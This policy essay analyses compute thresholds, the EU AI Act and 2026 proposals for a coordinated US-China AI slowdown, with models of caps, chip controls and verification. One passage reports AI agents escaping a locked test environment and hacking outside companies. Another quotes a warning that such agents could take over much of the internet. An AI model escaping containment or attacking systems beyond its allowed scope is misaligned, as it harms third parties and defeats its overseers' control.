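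Researchers have criticised the threshold without necessarily wanting lighter rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about catastrophic risks, was among the experts who backed revising it and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. If so, a new threshold would also soon need replacing, and the Commission might do better to rely more on tests of what models can do.

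Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to plan. According to the AI Act's recitals, developers plan their use of compute well before training, so they should be able to tell in advance whether they will pass the threshold. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can't know this in advance if the threshold may change before the run finishes.

### Delegation outside the EU

EU governments can tolerate losing a vote on the threshold partly because they share institutions that limit the Commission. Voters elect the Parliament, and judges can annul a delegated act that exceeds the Commission's powers. The governments also have decades of experience with majority voting. Only 27 of the UN's 193 members belong to this system. The United States and China do not, although their companies must follow the rules in Europe. Arab48 reports that in August 2026 the Commission sent safety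 questions to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could formally object if the Commission changed the threshold for those companies.

Technical staff have a similar power in MIRI's November draft, but either the United States or China can stop them with a single objection. The two governments might give up that veto more readily if the staff could lower the cap only by a limited amount each year. The treaty would also need a limit on the total reduction, because three yearly cuts of two thirds would leave less than 4 per cent of the original cap. It should require the staff to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if they leave the cap unchanged. The AI Act has no such deadline for its threshold, which has made it easy for the Commission to put off deciding whether to change it.

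## The 2026 proposals for a US-Chinese slowdown

The EU can set thresholds for models that companies offer in Europe, but it can't make American and Chinese developers build more slowly. In 2026, employees of several American AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for one that would eventually include China. The US and China have since created a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed to any limits on training runs, chips or data centres.

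### From a staff letter to the Washington summit

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

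A week later, employees of rival companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its central request, that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted governments to have the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

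Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei also thought that agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research.

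He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to check, while training continues. Under his three-step plan, every leading company would give evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

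Neither government welcomed the idea. On 13 September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

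Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the talks, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which would next meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

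The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about AI more capable than people. China's foreign ministry described the same two results in an eight-point consensus. Its only comment on the new name was that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Even the incident channel needs much preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations would allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United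 States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### What November added

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

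Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the United States released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026)). But the new agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could respect it fully while training models as fast as it liked.

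BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the result in terms that sound firmer than Bessent's. Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes a hidden agreement on limits unlikely. He said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

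Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with proposals for American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers these thresholds to caps on compute, and that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

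### Whether China would accept second place

Amodei's plan depends on the United States staying ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If American models are seven months ahead, American companies can delay by less than seven months. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", and would keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking its cooperation on safety.

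Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a serious problem for the plan, because a government that always wants a bigger lead before it slows down will never slow down. A government that slows down to protect its lead also has little reason to let a treaty reduce it.

Many people in China see the American debate over slowing AI as an argument about how to hold their country back. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that draws on China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate shared the aim of containing China. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* gives a less official version of this view. Its American author told someone in Beijing how the superpowers had learned to coordinate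 on nuclear weapons, and the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Chinese officials support cooperation on safety in general terms. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Three days earlier, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings" when asked about a new American-led pact on AI supply chains (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). These statements are compatible with almost any division of compute, so they don't show whether China would insist on equality or settle for a smaller gap.

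In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips are the most obvious target because China still depends on American designs for much of its best computing power.

An invented example shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China expects to have 60 units of compute in five years if it can keep buying and renting American chips, but only 30 if it can't. China would refuse a treaty that allowed it 45 units if it expected to keep getting the chips, but might sign if it believed the threat.

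But the threat works only if the United States also promises to lift its chip controls if China signs. If the controls stay in place, China may be entitled to 45 units but unable to get more than 30. Its only gain from the treaty would then be American restraint. Amodei's combination of cooperation and continued export controls has this weakness, and so might any deal in which the United States treats chips as a separate matter.

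A promise to stop throttling would also be hard to believe, because the United States has changed its chip rules so often and has already used much of the pressure that a negotiator might want to hold back. China might reasonably ask for a treaty that guarantees chip sales and allows it to build above its limit if the sales stop. American officials would dislike this because they would be giving up their best means of punishing China for cheating.

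David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, opposes a slowdown for a different reason. He argues that an unverifiable deal would give China the lead. Goldstein and Salib are partly addressing a different question, since a deal could offer China acceptable terms and still be impossible to verify. But a fairer deal would give China less reason to cheat, so the terms affect how much verification the United States would need.

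### A freeze, equal additions and a common ceiling

"Slowing down together" can mean several things, and they lead to very different rankings. Suppose state A has 100 units of compute and state B has 15. These numbers are invented, but the gap is roughly what might separate a strong leader from a serious rival.

| Rule | A after five years | B after five years | A's advantage | Difference in units |
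|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | 85 |
| Each grows by 20% a year | 249 | 37 | 6.7 to 1 | 212 |
| Each adds 10 units a year | 150 | 65 | 2.3 to 1 | 85 |
| Neither may exceed 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | As low as 1 to 1 | As low as 0 |

The first two rules keep the ratio the same, although both states build a great deal under the second. Equal growth rates more than double the difference in units, though they may sound fair when announced.

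Equal additions keep the difference at 85 units but steadily reduce the ratio, which after *t* years is (100 + 10*t*) / (15 + 10*t*). The ratio falls to 2 to 1 after seven years and to 1.5 to 1 after 15 and a half, but B never catches up. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China insists on some route out of second place, equal additions don't meet that condition. They might still be good enough in practice, since better algorithms could easily cancel a lead of 1.5 to 1.

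A common ceiling lets B reach parity if B can build or buy the chips. To get from 15 to 100 units in five years, B must add 17 a year. If A's export controls hold B to three a year, B will have 30 units after five years and A will still have more than three times as many, even though the treaty allows B to catch up.

The same voting rule also protects different states under each arrangement. Suppose changing the limits requires both states' consent. Under a freeze, B can't gain anything without A's consent, so the veto preserves A's lead. Under equal additions, B's share rises every year unless both states agree to stop it, so B benefits from the veto. Negotiators who expected A to resist every later revision could write the revisions into the schedule at the start, as the ozone negotiators did with future cuts.

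A would have to accept its share of the two states' compute falling from 87 per cent to 70 per cent after five years of equal additions, or to 50 per cent if B reached the common ceiling. In the earlier bargaining example, the leading state had most reason to break a treaty when it expected a large and sudden loss. Equal additions spread the loss over many years, so A should find them easier to tolerate than a ceiling that B could reach quickly.

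Albert Wenger's proposal comes closest to a limit on additions. Wenger, a venture capitalist, suggests in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres can be built. He thinks self-improving AI will depend heavily on adding capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. He also expects companies to benefit, because their customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do.

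Wenger doesn't specify how the two countries would share the new capacity. If each may build the same number of gigawatts, his plan matches the third row of the table. If each country's limit is proportional to its existing capacity, the plan matches the second row, and if the limit is zero, it matches the first. All three versions fit his description, but China might sign one and denounce another.

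Measuring in gigawatts favours the country with better chips, because they do more work with the same electricity. If A's chips are twice as efficient as B's, equal additions of electrical capacity might bring A 20 units a year and B 10. After five years A would have 200 units and B 65, a ratio of 3.1 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1. American chip controls would then keep affecting the ranking even though both countries had added the same electrical capacity.

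A common ceiling on each country's total compute would resemble Japan's demand in 1934 for one upper limit for every navy. MIRI's draft and Miotti's also set a common ceiling, but on single training runs. With a ceiling of five units per run, A could do 20 of the largest permitted runs at once and B only three. B would be allowed to build a model as large as any new model A built, but A could try many more ideas, so A's researchers would probably learn faster.

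Amodei's thresholds for capability don't fit the table, because a law based on them would bind only American developers, and the Chinese total would still depend on China and the export controls. If both countries adopted similar thresholds, they would create a ceiling on capability that China could catch up to and that neither country could pass until its safety work was good enough. Someone would have to judge whether it was, and each government would suspect the other's judges of being lenient.

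### How long a lead would survive

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to doubt that China would overtake a slower United States. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if China couldn't follow American progress closely. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American developers' compute, or their use of AI in research, would lose the United States a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. The United States might therefore be able to regulate its companies without an agreement with China.

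In the mathematical model of a two-country deal in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower overtakes the leader if the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

Suppose the United States is 6.5 months ahead and cuts its pace to half of normal. If Chinese companies working alone can manage only 40 per cent of the normal American pace, they never catch up. If they can manage 80 per cent, they close the gap by 0.3 months every month and draw level after about 22 months. The United States would keep its lead through a one-year slowdown in either case, but would lose it during a three-year slowdown if Chinese companies could manage 80 per cent. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would be without American work to follow, and the United States can find out for sure only by slowing down.

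A mutual deal adds the danger that one country will secretly resume work. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a deal holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time depends heavily on their starting positions. Suppose both countries stop when A is six months ahead, and a 12-month lead would be decisive. If A secretly resumes at its normal pace, it would have a decisive lead in six months. If B does so instead, it would need 18 months, six to catch up and 12 more to build a decisive lead.

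If it takes eight months to discover a secret project and respond to it, the leading country, A, can cheat successfully but the trailing country, B, cannot. B therefore has more reason than A to demand strict inspections, which is nearly the reverse of the usual American complaint. Sacks's concern still applies in a narrower form, because B could catch up in six months, before anyone had responded. A country that would consider losing its lead a disaster needs much faster inspections than one that fears only a decisive defeat.

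If the two started level, each would need 12 months, and an eight-month response would protect both. In this respect, reducing the gap could make a deal easier to keep. The advantage disappears if AI can improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months is decisive, because countries that started level would then both be exposed.

Wenger thinks verification is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons. Very large data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, and a few suppliers make most advanced chips. He would have states declare their largest sites, account for their chips and admit inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. This should work reasonably well for his own limit, because hiding a new gigawatt site for eight months would be difficult. It would reveal much less about what researchers were doing in existing data centres,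 so a limit on the speed of research would need inspectors inside the companies.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that a deal would need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. The examples suggest that this self-interest might be narrow, because the United States must expect to keep enough of its lead, China must expect to catch up enough, and both must expect to detect cheating in time.

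### What other states would get

Wenger would let countries other than the US and China build more large data centres to serve their own people. This is generous but hard to reconcile with a freeze. If B stays at 15 units while a third state with one unit adds ten a year, the third state overtakes B in the second year and has 51 units after five. B would hardly accept that. A's companies might also rent most of the new capacity, which would let A keep expanding abroad. The rule would therefore have to count compute by who uses it as well as where it is located.

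Third states would also want to know who could change their allowance later. In September, 22 leaders from outside the two powers called for control of frontier models. Such a call can put pressure on Washington and Beijing and may help smaller states bargain together, but it gives them no vote on a limit that the two powers set between themselves.

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting open to every member state, including the US and China. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only non-military AI and ends with a summary by its two chairs, so it resembles a treaty review conference, although there is no treaty to review. The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts who report each year on AI's risks and benefits.

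The panel could become more useful than the dialogue. A treaty could require its parties to consider the panel's findings whenever they reviewed a cap, much as parties to the ozone treaty rely on expert assessments. Brazil or Kenya would then have some influence over the evidence for a revision, but none over the decision. The United States would probably resist even this, because Trump opposes global regulation.

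China has its own plan for a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which Li Qiang proposed at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. A year later the conference chair's statement recorded an agreement to establish the organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). China's 2025 action plan calls for international open-source communities, shared technical documents and help for poorer countries to build AI capacity, which suggests what such a body might do.

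These are forms of access, and for most countries they matter more now than a vote on caps they are far from reaching. But they depend on China's willingness to keep sharing. A member with a vote on the organisation's budget could complain if the help stopped, but it couldn't make Chinese companies publish their next model.

Whether the organisation could help to revise limits depends more on its voting rules and membership than on its name or location. If each member had one vote, developing countries could outvote China, which might then keep serious questions out of the organisation. Votes in proportion to contributions would give China roughly the position the United States had in Intelsat in 1964. If the United States were not a member, the organisation could not change a limit on American companies under any voting rule.

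The same problem arises in the American-led group. The pact that Mao criticised was a declaration that the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed in San Francisco on 15 November. Tseng reports that they agreed to set up working groups and that five were proposed, on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. A partner can use these groups to argue for better access to chips, and to object if Washington offers China terms that it has refused its partners. That may give India more influence over a US-Chinese deal than a speech in Geneva would, but only as long as the United States wants India's cooperation.
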